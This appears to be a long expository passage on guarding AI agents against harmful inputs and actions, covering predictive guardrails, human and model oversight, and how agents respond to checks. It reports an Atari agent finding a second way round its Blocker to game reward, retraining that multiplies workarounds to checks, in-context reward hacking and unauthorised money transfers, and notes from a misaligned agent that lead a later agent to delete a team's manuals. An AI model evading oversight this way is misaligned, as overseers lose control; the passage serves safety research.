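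*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that MOReL trains an ensemble of forward models and treats a state-action pair as unknown if their predictions differ by more than a threshold. It relies on this disagreement because nobody can compute the distance between a model's predictions and the true distribution without already knowing that distribution. MOReL matched or beat earlier methods on common benchmarks, with the best results in 12 of 20 test configurations. It shapes a policy during training and doesn't screen a deployed agent, but a lookahead check could use the same rule and treat any action with an unreliable prediction as dangerous.

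Avoiding unfamiliar states one step at a time isn't enough, because a familiar action can lead to an unfamiliar place. The clean install is a routine procedure that a novelty check would pass, even though it ends with a choice that the agent may never have faced in training. Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, address this with a score that covers the whole future. If P(s, a) is the density of a state and action in the training data, the score is

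G(s₀, a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t ≥ 0 of −ln P(sₜ, aₜ)].

G measures the least familiar point that the agent must pass through after taking a₀, even if it makes the best choices afterwards. Suppose action 1 has a density of 0.5 now but leads to states where the density is never above 0.01, while action 2 has a density of 0.2 now and can keep it there. A novelty check that requires a current density of at least 0.1 allows both actions and ranks action 1 higher. G is at least 4.6 for action 1 and 1.6 for action 2. The corresponding limit is −ln 0.1, or 2.3, so only action 2 passes.

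Running an ordinary density check over a longer planning period doesn't solve the problem. For any number of steps, Kang and colleagues construct a case in which the agent stays in familiar states for exactly that many steps, after which every action leads to an unfamiliar one. A correct G avoids this failure. In practice, developers have to learn G from data, which reintroduces some error, and the guarantee weakens over time if they discount the future.

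The limit also needs tuning. In tests, a simulated one-legged robot fell over under a loose limit, hopped to its target under a moderate one, and stood still under a strict one. A web agent under a strict limit might open only the official documentation.

### ReGuard, a guardrail that can recover

Pandya and colleagues applied these ideas to language-model agents. Most guardrails for such agents can only refuse an action, but refusing to steer a car that is heading for an obstacle causes a crash. Their system, ReGuard, is a small language model with 1 billion parameters that reads a text description of the situation. It is both the monitor, which scores the agent's proposed action, and the fallback policy, which replaces that action if the score isn't positive.

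ReGuard learns from what happens in a simulator, without labels that mark texts as safe or unsafe. In the conference version of their paper, Pandya and colleagues train its score Q to satisfy

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ)ℓ(s′) + γ min{ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′)},

where z is the model's internal representation of the history so far, and s′ and z′ are what follow after action a. The minimum passes a future low point back to the earlier actions that made it unavoidable.

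The first test was a driving simulation in which the model steers past obstacles. The table shows the results when each fallback policy drove the whole way.

| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Policy with direct access to the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
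| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer ones may drive better. ReGuard's monitor also has a weakness that these results don't show. It correctly identified only 56% of the actions from which its own fallback policy could not recover, and wrongly predicted that the policy could recover from the other 44%.

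When Pandya and colleagues used the guardrails to protect three other language models while they were driving, ReGuard produced the highest success rate with each. Another monitor, trained to predict only whether the next action would cause a crash, had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation stopped whenever that monitor raised an alarm. Pairing it with a good fallback policy barely improved the success rate because, like the one-step check in the clean install, it raised the alarm too late for the fallback to help.

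The second test was a shopping site where the agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 before checkout by removing up to five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o, while the model that ReGuard was built from succeeded from five. One cart shows how a step that lowers the total can still put the budget out of reach. It held seven items worth $469.89, so at least two had to remain. An unprotected model with 8 billion parameters first removed items costing $68.50 and $23.95, and could still have succeeded. It then removed one costing $14.47, after which the two cheapest items left cost $50.99 together. The model finished at $118.98, compared with $40.94 for ReGuard.

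In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver, played by another language model. The driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, with ReGuard intervening at 62.1% of steps. When the driver listened only to urgent-sounding advice, its success rate rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers gave ReGuard the correct direction to steer, so the test mainly measured how well it could persuade the driver.

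ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably reports harmful outcomes, and the researchers acknowledge that many kinds of agent don't have one. The developer would need to simulate forums, repositories and broken installations. ReGuard's safety rule is also fixed during training, so the developer would need a new guardrail for each definition of harm. None of the three test environments included anyone trying to mislead the agent, so the results don't show how ReGuard would handle a manipulative page.

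### Language models as forward models

A general-purpose language model can already predict roughly what will happen when someone deletes a file or clicks a button, so it can act as a forward model without a simulator. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses one to protect agents that operate a computer. The paper describes an agent that changes a machine's main Python installation to get a project running. The change fixes the immediate problem but breaks other software that depends on the old version, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system.

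For each action the agent is considering, SafePred's model predicts the next screen and the likely effect on the rest of the task, including whether the action creates an obstacle that can't be undone. It then compares both predictions with written safety policies and gives the action a risk score. The agent may choose any action whose score is within the limit. If none qualifies, the agent receives an explanation of the predicted risks, revises its plan and tries again. *SafePred* reports safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks and up to 21.4% better task performance than guardrails that judge only the current step. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar method to agents that operate phones, and also screens the user's instruction.

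An independent test was less favourable. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four models with and without a predictive gate that could block their actions. In office tasks, they scored from 0 to 100 how well the agents followed safety rules. In simulated household tasks, they measured the share of runs that the agent completed and the researchers could confirm as safe.

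| Agent's model | Office tasks, without and with the gate | Household tasks, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 23.0%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 20.4%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 28.3%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 27.5%, 26.0% |

The gate helped all four models in the office tasks but only one in the household tasks. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens in the office tasks and 3.2 times as many in the household tasks. When the prediction was only advice, agents that consulted it in the office tasks changed their action about nine times in ten, but safety improved in at most a fifth of the cases measured.

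When the researchers also deliberately corrupted the predictions, some of the safety gains remained. Part of the benefit may therefore come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of the prediction's content. A company that sees fewer accidents after installing a predictive guardrail can't conclude from this alone that its forward model is accurate.

### Comparing a prediction with what arrives

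An early detector instead used a forward model to test an input after it had arrived. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, studied agents that play Atari games from images of the screen. An attacker can make such an agent choose a different move by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The detector predicts the current image from earlier images and moves. The agent's policy then processes both the predicted and the actual image, and the detector compares the move probabilities the policy produces for each image.

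Suppose the policy assigns 80% to up, 10% to down and 10% to staying still for the predicted image, but 10%, 80% and 10% for the actual one. The absolute differences between these probabilities add up to 1.4. If this sum exceeds a threshold, the detector reports an attack, and the agent can act on the predicted image instead. In five games with attacks on half the steps, the method compared favourably with three detectors that examined single images. Agents also kept playing well when attackers altered a large share of the images.

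The policy processes the actual image, so this detector protects the agent's next move but doesn't keep the input out. Detection in Pong improved as the forward model became more accurate. The researchers trained that model on a million images per game. They expected the method to work in games and controlled robot settings, where the next image is fairly predictable, but not easily in the open world. They tested it only against attackers who didn't know about the detector.

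### What a forward model can't foresee

Errors compound over a long prediction, as they do over an agent's run. A forward model that gets each step right 95% of the time gets all 20 steps of a prediction right only about 36% of the time. Kang and colleagues note that planners of this kind often look only 10 or 20 steps ahead, a small fraction of a full task. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that language models' safety predictions also got much worse over longer horizons. Overall accuracy could hide this, because most steps are safe, so a model that usually predicts "safe" can score well while missing many dangerous steps.

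For an agent that reads the web, the content of the next page is a harder problem than how far ahead the model must predict. A forward model can predict that a link leads to a forum thread with several suggested fixes, but it usually can't predict what those fixes are or whether one of them is a trap. The Atari method would fail here because agents open pages to get information they can't predict, so almost every useful page would differ from its prediction. In the clean install, the forward model could recognise the danger only if it knew that the official site had withdrawn the old version. *SafePred* points out that an attacker can insert something at any stage of a task, which no prediction made beforehand can reliably cover. This is one reason its model describes long-term effects in general terms instead of simulating every later screen.

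A forward model accurate enough to write out a manipulative page word for word would create a different problem, because the model judging the prediction would read the same text that the check was supposed to keep from the agent. Lin and colleagues considered a similar attack in 2017, in which an attacker makes the forward model produce an image that deceives the policy, but they knew of no model that could produce such an image. Language models can write persuasive text, so the possibility is now harder to dismiss. The forward model may also be exposed to an attacker's text before it predicts anything. SafePred's model, for example, reads the current screen, which can already contain such text.

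Agent developers could limit the forward model's output to a few fixed facts, such as the type of page, whether the agent will run code from it and whether the user can undo the result. Like the metadata that Chrome's critic receives, this summary would protect the judge but leave out useful evidence. In the developer's case, the judge could use it to require a backup before the agent deletes her library, but the agent couldn't use it to decide which reply in the thread to trust.

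## Referring doubtful inputs to an overseer

Automatic checks leave some inputs in doubt. A novelty check may flag the crash record from the company's test machine without showing whether the agent will misread it. A forward model may predict that a clean install will delete the old library but have no information on whether the developer has another copy at home. The agent can then stop and refer the decision to an overseer. How well this works depends on when the agent asks, what the overseer sees and how the system uses the answer.

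### A judge of whole transcripts

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general model of such a judge. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we wouldn't accept it happening even once. In his model, an agent works through a series of episodes, each producing a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. An *oracle* can examine any transcript and decide whether it is catastrophic.

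The oracle should label a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and its observations were plausible enough that we could expect the agent to cope with them. For example, the label applies if the developer's agent leaks her passwords after reading a hostile forum reply, because hostile replies are common, but not if the agent goes wrong only after a sequence of screens that no real website would produce.

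In Christiano's model, the agent can consult the oracle during training but not while it is acting, because nobody has time to review each action. The oracle can also label invented transcripts, so training can start before the agent has done anything in the real world. His simplest procedure searches all possible environments for one in which the current agent causes a catastrophe, trains the agent on the resulting transcript with a reward of −1, and repeats until the search finds none. This works in principle, but the search takes exponential time. A version that needs less computation trains a second model to act as the environment and provoke catastrophes. The agent starts a real episode only after this adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. Christiano doubted that this would be enough on its own.

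*Online Learning 2* describes Jessica Taylor's idea of shortening the search by drawing training inputs from a guess about where the dangerous ones are. The number of trials then depends on how wrong the guess might be rather than on how rare a catastrophe has to be. But the guess must be at least partly right about every policy the learner might choose, which is very hard to arrange, according to the post.

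For a weak agent, the oracle can be a person. A more capable agent might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a person, so Christiano argued that the oracle should be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the agent. Suppose the stranger's repository contains an installation script in an obscure programming language. A reviewer who can't read that language may see nothing wrong with the script, so her approval gives the agent little evidence that it is safe.

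Christiano also assumed that some policies never cause a catastrophe in any environment. A commenter pointed out that this can't hold if the oracle judges only outcomes, because an environment could produce a catastrophe regardless of what the agent did. The oracle therefore has to judge whether the agent could have known better, which is harder than recognising a catastrophe.

### Human intervention in three Atari games

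Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested a version in which a person reviews a learning agent's actions before they happen, as the agent plays a slowed-down video game. If the agent proposes a catastrophic action, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The system records every decision, and a classifier called the Blocker learns to imitate them. After about four and a half hours, the person stops and the Blocker takes over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training.

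Nothing in an Atari game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose one outcome in each game to treat as a catastrophe. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 of these catastrophes in each game.

| Game | What counted as a catastrophe | Result with the person and then the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
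| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Road Runner was harder because a player can die in many ways, and because dying could raise the agent's score. An agent that died at the right moment repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, the agent found another way, in the top right corner of the screen, and its death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained Blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. A few careless answers from an overseer can therefore do a lot of damage once a classifier learns to copy them.

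The Blocker also had to stay in place, because in Pong a trained agent still attempted a catastrophic action about once in every 100 games, despite the penalties. Saunders and colleagues attribute this to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network forgets what it learned earlier as it learns new things. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers switched off both further learning and the randomness in the agent's choices.

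They estimate the overseer's working time as

C = t × ρ × N,

where t is the time needed to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must watch for each such example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that well behaved, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. A developer who wants to train a Blocker on a fairly safe web agent would face the same problem, because most of what the overseer watched would be uneventful.

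In all three games, the overseer could prevent a catastrophe just before it happened. Many catastrophes can't be stopped that late, so Evans, in *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, suggests that overseers block well before an action becomes dangerous. With a manipulative page, the overseer has to block it before the agent reads it.

### Choosing when to ask

Having a person watch every step doesn't save the developer much work. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the overseer could take a break whenever the agent is far from danger and in familiar territory. They add the demanding condition that, for any new kind of catastrophe, the rule that decides when to call the overseer must either call them or block the action itself.

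Researchers in imitation learning have tried several such rules. They started from DAgger, a method Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, which asks an expert what to do in the situations the learner reaches. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on training robots, a variant called HG-DAgger lets the human supervisor decide when to take over. SafeDAgger, from *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2016), gives that decision to a trained safety policy, which hands control to the expert when it isn't safe for the learner to drive. This reduces the number of questions to the expert. It also keeps the learner from crashing early, so it can collect examples from much further along the road.

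*ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases the decision on both novelty and risk, within a budget for the supervisor's attention. Using both makes sense for the developer's agent, because a risk rule alone would miss the crash record, which is unfamiliar but has no obvious bad consequences, and a novelty rule alone would miss the clean install, which is routine but can't be undone. A budget keeps the overseer's workload predictable, but it won't cover every dangerous input on a day with unusually many.

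*UniIntervene++* takes automation further by training a separate agent to decide when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control, with the human as a last resort. The paper also describes RLIF, a training method that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward, so the learner benefits even if the human's correction wasn't very good.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut argues for letting the agent itself ask an overseer for help. He says constant supervision needs too many people and may be too slow to check every action. Using another AI system as the supervisor helps only if that system doesn't fail in the same unfamiliar situations.

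His group tested this in CoinRun, a game in which the agent has to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent got it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level and compared rules for deciding when it should do so.

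One of the two best rules was to ask for help when the agent's most probable action had a low probability. The other was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, which worked because an agent that has been running for a long time without finishing is probably in trouble. More sophisticated novelty detectors, including an ensemble, did no better than choosing levels at random. Plaut suggests that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors normally encounter. A single changed link on a familiar page could be just as hard to detect.

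Language models act more safely when told when to quit. In another of the group's experiments, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks with software tools. A prompt listing situations in which the model must quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Plaut notes that some of the improvement may have come from the reminder about safety rather than from quitting. The models also decided whether to quit after reading the material, so the prompt couldn't have protected them from a page written to make them confident.

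### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, prove that an idealised agent can ask an overseer less and less often and still avoid disasters it has never seen. The agent considers many *world-models*, which are hypotheses about how its environment responds to actions, and assigns each a probability based on how well it has predicted events so far. It selects the most probable models, in order, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

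Suppose the developer's agent is considering two plans, and its set contains three world-models. In two of them, the official site still offers the old version of the library, and a clean install scores 0.9. In the third, the old version is gone and the clean install scores 0. Making a backup first takes longer but scores 0.8 in all three. The pessimistic agent makes the backup, even if the third model is much less likely than the others.

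An agent this cautious would explore very little, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who can choose an action on the agent's behalf. At each step, the agent randomly picks one world-model and one model of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

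The safety guarantee covers events that haven't happened before. For a given event, the probability that the agent never causes it for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the true world-model. The constant c compares w with the probability the agent gives to a second model, which is identical except that all rewards drop to zero forever once the event happens. Both models make the same predictions until the event happens, so no observation before then can count against the second one. If β is high enough, the second model stays in the agent's set of models, and any plan that causes the event has a worst-case value of zero.

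If w is 0.01 and c is 0.1, the agent needs a β of 0.99999 to be 99% sure of not causing the event. The result is attractive because nobody has to describe the event to the agent in advance. It would cover running a stranger's code that leaks passwords, provided the agent's class of models includes one that recognises such a leak. But if such a leak has happened before, the theorem no longer protects against another.

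Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of it asking the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold in the limit, with no figure for how long the agent takes to get there. The proofs assume that the true world is among the agent's models and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. Even then, the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

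They also point out that a mentor who only watches and intervenes may not recognise a series of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken those actions. This suggests that, when there is time, agents should ask overseers what they would do themselves, as well as whether a proposed action is acceptable. For example, a developer might approve an unfamiliar installation script that the agent shows her, even though she would never have looked for it.

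### How many questions are enough

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, derive rates. In their model, an agent receives an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the right action, or at least the action the mentor would take. The payoff μ(x, y) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step if the agent takes action y on input x. The agent tries to maximise the product of these chances, because a catastrophe at any step counts as total failure.

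The agent never sees the payoffs, so it can learn only from the mentor. For this to be possible, what the mentor does on one input must be informative about similar inputs. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization*:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖.

Here π(x) is the mentor's action on input x, and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between two inputs. If L is 0.1 and the inputs are 0.2 apart, applying the mentor's answer for one input to the other adds at most 2 percentage points to the risk.

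This assumption alone isn't enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks on a shrinking share of steps can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into 10,000 sections, and knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent predict it in the next. If the agent takes a million steps but asks only 1,000 questions, it never asks about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. With L equal to 1, the average wrong action adds a risk of only 0.000025. Over a million steps, though, these risks add up to about 11, which leaves about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

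The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues keeps a weight for each candidate policy and asks the mentor what to do on a small, random share of steps. After each answer, it lowers the weights of policies that would have acted differently. These random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes. On other steps, the algorithm picks a policy according to the weights, and asks the mentor if the mentor has never chosen that policy's proposed action on a sufficiently similar input. This check limits how much harm each mistake can do.

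With this algorithm, the extra risk compared with the mentor shrinks to zero as T grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks a question. How fast they shrink depends heavily on n, the number of features that describe an input. The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Features (n) | Extra risk shrinks like | Questions grow like | Steps before the bound on questions falls to 10% of steps |
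|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | T^(5/6) | 1 million |
| 2 | T^(−1/5) | T^(9/10) | 10 billion |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | T^(41/42) | 10^42 |

These are upper bounds, so an agent might need far fewer questions in practice. But describing a web page takes many more than ten features, so the theorem doesn't rule out the developer's agent asking about nearly every input.

The definition of "simple enough to learn" also matters when somebody is trying to mislead the agent. The weaker version requires the inputs to be partly random, so an adversary can influence which kinds of input are likely but can't choose one exactly. A web page doesn't meet this requirement, because the person who writes it chooses every word. The stronger version allows an adversary to choose inputs exactly, but it excludes even some very simple policies, such as acting whenever a number exceeds an unknown threshold.

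Plaut reports that his group has since extended the result to environments where actions have lasting effects and the agent gets no second attempt. In both settings, the agent can safely observe an input before deciding whether to ask for help. An input check can't assume that observing is safe, so a developer applying the theory would have to treat a link as the input and opening it as the action. The agent would then decide whether to ask while knowing little more than the address.

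### A hundred hours a day

Suppose a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, each task produces two referrals, and a reviewer needs three minutes for each referral. The reviews take 100 hours a day, which is more than 12 people can do in eight-hour shifts without a break. If the agents run around the clock, at least four reviewers have to be at work at all times.

Two referrals per task is a plausible figure. An agent would make about that many if it read 200 pages per task, 1 in 1,000 of them manipulative, and screened them with a content classifier whose miss rate and false alarm rate were both 1%. Over the day's 1,000 tasks, the classifier would refer 198 manipulative pages and about 2,000 harmless ones, and would miss two manipulative pages.

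Suppose the reviewers, who see about ten harmless pages for every hostile one, wrongly approve a fifth of the hostile ones. They then let through about 40 manipulative pages a day, compared with the two that the classifier missed. Halving the reviewers' error rate would keep out 20 more pages a day, while halving the classifier's miss rate would keep out only one. A company that sends doubtful cases to tired people may therefore gain more by reducing their errors than by improving the classifier.

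The one-fifth is only an illustration, but the studies that Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite found that frequent permission requests made people less careful, which gives reason to expect lapses of this kind. A system can measure how often they happen by mixing in known hostile pages and counting how many the reviewers approve. This adds to the reviewers' workload, but it also gives them more hostile pages to find.

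The company could instead let a trusted model decide the easy cases. If the model settled 80% of referrals, the reviewers' work would fall to 20 hours a day, though the model might make some mistakes. The company could also group identical cases. If a classifier keeps flagging the same tool's output format, one decision can cover hundreds of referrals. Because a mistake would affect all of them, each approval should apply as narrowly as possible, for example to one version of a page rather than to everything on the same site.

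Delay is also a problem. Plaut suggests that agents act cautiously until help arrives, for example by doing nothing or following a safe fallback. Saunders and colleagues mention blocking the action and letting a person judge it later. Waiting suits the developer's agent, which can read the official documentation until it gets a verdict on the repository, but it suits a car much less, because the car keeps moving while the overseer thinks.

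### The overseer reads it too

To judge a doubtful page, an overseer normally has to read what the system is keeping from the agent. The danger depends on the page and the reader. A planted command addressed to AI agents has little power over a person, who will probably find it odd, but a trusted model may well obey it, particularly if its training resembled the agent's. False evidence and one-sided arguments work on people too. The vendor's hint that the free library is unsafe could worry a human reviewer as easily as it misleads the agent.

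A misled overseer can do more harm than a misled agent because the system may apply the overseer's mistaken approval to many tasks or use it to train a Blocker. The agent may also reasonably trust an approved page more than one it found itself.

Some precautions are easy to add. An overseer model can work without tools or memory, like a separate copy that only computes novelty scores, and answer only "admit" or "refuse". The company can also have a person and a model judge the page separately and admit it only if both approve it, since text that fools one may not fool the other. This causes more false alarms.

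Another option is to show the overseer less. The agent could write a summary, but if it has already read something manipulative, the summary may repeat the manipulation. Software could instead show only the suspicious segment or a few facts about the page, much as Google shields Chrome's critic from page content. But the overseer received the case because the automatic checks couldn't settle it, and with no more information than they had, the overseer probably can't either.

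### Splitting an input among many readers

Christiano proposed a more ambitious solution, which he called *security amplification*. He measured a system's security by how difficult it is to find an input that makes the system behave badly. The goal is to combine many copies of an existing reader, such as a careful person, into a system that is much harder to attack than the reader alone. The method has to work without anyone knowing what the successful attacks look like.

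His method for this was *meta-execution*, which breaks a task into small questions and gives each to a separate copy of the reader, so that no copy sees the whole input. To process a sentence, one copy might receive only "a sentence with this list of words", while other copies hold the words and answer questions about them. To assess an argument, a copy might consider whether a conclusion follows from two premises, without reading the paragraph written to make it sound convincing. An attacker who controls the page then controls only part of what each copy reads. The rest depends on how the other copies phrase their questions, which they can vary at random.

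Christiano also sketched why this might work. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a well-meaning person who makes up questions by many different methods would come up with the question Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q),

so a question that turns up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits. Suppose that the simplest attack on a single reader has a complexity of 27 bits, and that the system can break every question down into pieces of less than 27 bits. No reader would then meet an attack. If the readers also remain cooperative as a group, an attack on the whole system would have to be more complex than one on a single reader, and repeating the process could raise the bar further.

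The pieces are simpler only if each one leaves out enough of the original question. In Christiano's calculation, if a question splits into 16 pieces, someone who sees one piece should have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original, so each piece has to leave out about five bits of information.

People could test whether simple questions are safe. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year. Christiano felt fairly comfortable assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a thoughtful, well-briefed reader, but not assuming the same of 10^30. He suspected that people actively looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would.

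He later added a note to the proposal saying that he still considered the general approach plausible, but that it had become clear meta-execution couldn't work on its own.

Wei Dai objected that readers who see only small pieces of an input lose the understanding they need. His main example is translation. A bilingual person knows far more about two languages than she can explain, but she can use that knowledge only when she sees a whole sentence in context. If she sees one word at a time, she can do little more than look each one up in a dictionary.

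Dai argued the same applies to understanding what a user wants. Many sentences are ambiguous, and a reader with a shallow grasp of the language often doesn't notice. A system made of such readers would interpret requests too literally without realising it. He also thought being helpful and leaving the user in control require judgement that people can't break down into explicit steps.

Christiano accepted that splitting tasks would sacrifice some abilities, leaving what he called an impoverished overseer. He hoped the system could compensate by learning from outside sources, such as dictionaries and human experts. Dai replied that this brings back the original problem. If the system shows an expert large pieces of material, the material may corrupt the expert, and the system then learns from someone who has been misled. If it shows the expert only small pieces, it doesn't get everything the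 expert knows.

If the vendor's page contained a hidden command to recommend the paid product, splitting would help a great deal, because a reader who saw only that sentence could report that it was an instruction to an AI agent, and the system could drop it. But if the page listed three real failures and omitted the fixes, three readers would each correctly confirm one failure, and none would have a reason to open the bug tracker and look for the fixes.

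## How the agent and its training respond to the checks

Whether a classifier, a tired reviewer or a team of partial readers decides about a page, the agent sees the outcome and picks its next action accordingly. In the notation of the loop, an agent without a check observes oₜ = O(eₜ), while an agent with one observes

oₜ = C(O(eₜ)),

where C is the check. C is now part of the agent's environment, just as the browser is. The same model will therefore have a different induced input distribution with the check than without it. If developers also train the agent on its screened runs, the check affects what the agent learns as well as what it reads.

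### Three agents behind the same check

The simplest agent is indifferent to the check. When the check refuses the stranger's repository, the developer's agent treats the refusal like a dead link and opens the next search result.

Repeated attempts weaken the check even though the agent isn't trying to get past it. If a classifier misses 1% of manipulative pages and the misses are independent, an agent that tries 20 such pages has an 18% chance of receiving at least one, and after 69 tries the chance is 50%. A limit on refusals per task would help, and Chrome's agent can already hand control back to the user after repeated failures.

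The case is harder when an agent is rewarded for results that the check blocks. Suppose the agent completes half its tasks when it stays within the check's limits. In 1 run out of 100, it finds a workaround by chance, such as an unlisted copy of a blocked repository, and then it always succeeds. The company retrains the agent on its successful runs. Runs with a workaround are twice as likely to be in the training data, so the odds of a workaround double with each round of retraining. After seven rounds, 56% of runs contain one, and after ten, 91%. Retraining on successful runs causes this increase without the agent ever having to plan to evade the check.

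Discarding the runs in which somebody notices a detour slows the growth in detours. In the example, detours become rarer only if the company catches more than half of them. Even then, the ones that nobody can detect keep doubling. The Atari agent probably followed the same pattern when it found a second way to die in Road Runner after the Blocker had closed off the first.

### An agent that avoids corrupting inputs

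A third agent cares about fixing the developer's library and doesn't want anything to corrupt its judgement. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues that such agents would steer away from inputs that exploit weaknesses in their values.

Turner uses "value" to mean anything inside an agent that pushes its decisions in a particular direction in some range of situations. A value can be inactive in other situations. He describes a man who is kind to his wife everywhere except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this about himself, he will stay away from the house. His kindness can protect her without being active in every situation, as long as it is active when he decides where to go.

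The argument depends on what the agent cares about. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother's evaluation of how hard he works. The child who wants a good evaluation does best with whichever plan his mother would rate highest, even if it fools her. To keep him working hard, her judgement would have to be right about every plan he could think of. The child who cares about the work itself gains nothing from a plan that only looks like work. If he can also think about his own thinking, he has a reason to avoid trains of thought that would trick him into overrating a plan.

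Turner accepts that any agent that picks the best-looking of several plans tends to pick one it has overrated, which is known as the *optimizer's curse*. But how much this matters depends on the search. If three plans are equally good and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, it overrates its choice by about 0.85 on average. With a million equally good plans, it overrates its choice by about 4.9. It could overrate a plan designed to fool it by much more, so it will tend to choose such plans if its search reaches them. Turner expects a reflective agent not to search among such plans, because it can predict that doing so won't get it what it values.

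Critics reply that an agent's search for plans with a high estimated value will find these plans anyway. The search can't distinguish good plans from overestimated ones. Training corrects the overestimates it exposes, but a new environment contains others. Training may also correct only the estimates, leaving the agent inclined to try odd plans that score well.

Defenders of Turner's view answer that the agent could aim its search at such errors, but that nothing makes it do so. An agent with some control over its own thinking chooses where to search, and training has rewarded it for studying how libraries break, not for probing its own estimates. Both sides are reasoning about hypothetical designs. Which side is right about a given agent probably depends on whether training made it more like the child who works or the child who wants a good evaluation.

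Even a favourable answer would only partly solve the problem of input screening. Turner's argument is about what an agent looks for, but an attacker can put a manipulative page where the agent would go for good reasons. The man in the example knows which house to avoid, while an agent usually has only a page's address to judge by. A careful agent would still make screening easier, because it would report its doubts and wouldn't try to get around a refusal.

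### What an agent writes, it may read later

Agents also produce some of their own inputs. Pan and colleagues (2024) studied language models whose outputs change the world and then return to their context. They call it *in-context reward hacking* when a model uses this loop to improve its score, with no change to its weights, and causes harmful side effects. One of their agents had to raise engagement with its posts on Twitter and could read its earlier posts before writing new ones. Over time, both engagement and the toxicity of the posts rose.

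They also describe a feedback loop through error messages, in which an agent that can't pay an invoice because of insufficient funds may move money from another account without permission. A refusal notice from an input check is a similar obstacle, so it should offer an acceptable next step, such as asking the user, rather than only report that the page is unavailable.

An agent can pass a goal to a later run through its notes. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, tested this in 20 scenarios with 11 models. They used a system prompt to make one agent *misaligned*, meaning that it pursued a goal its operator or user wouldn't endorse, and put it in a session where it couldn't act on that goal. A later agent with an ordinary prompt received the first agent's notes and an unrelated task. In one scenario, the later agent deleted the only copy of a team's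 operating manuals, following an instruction in the notes.

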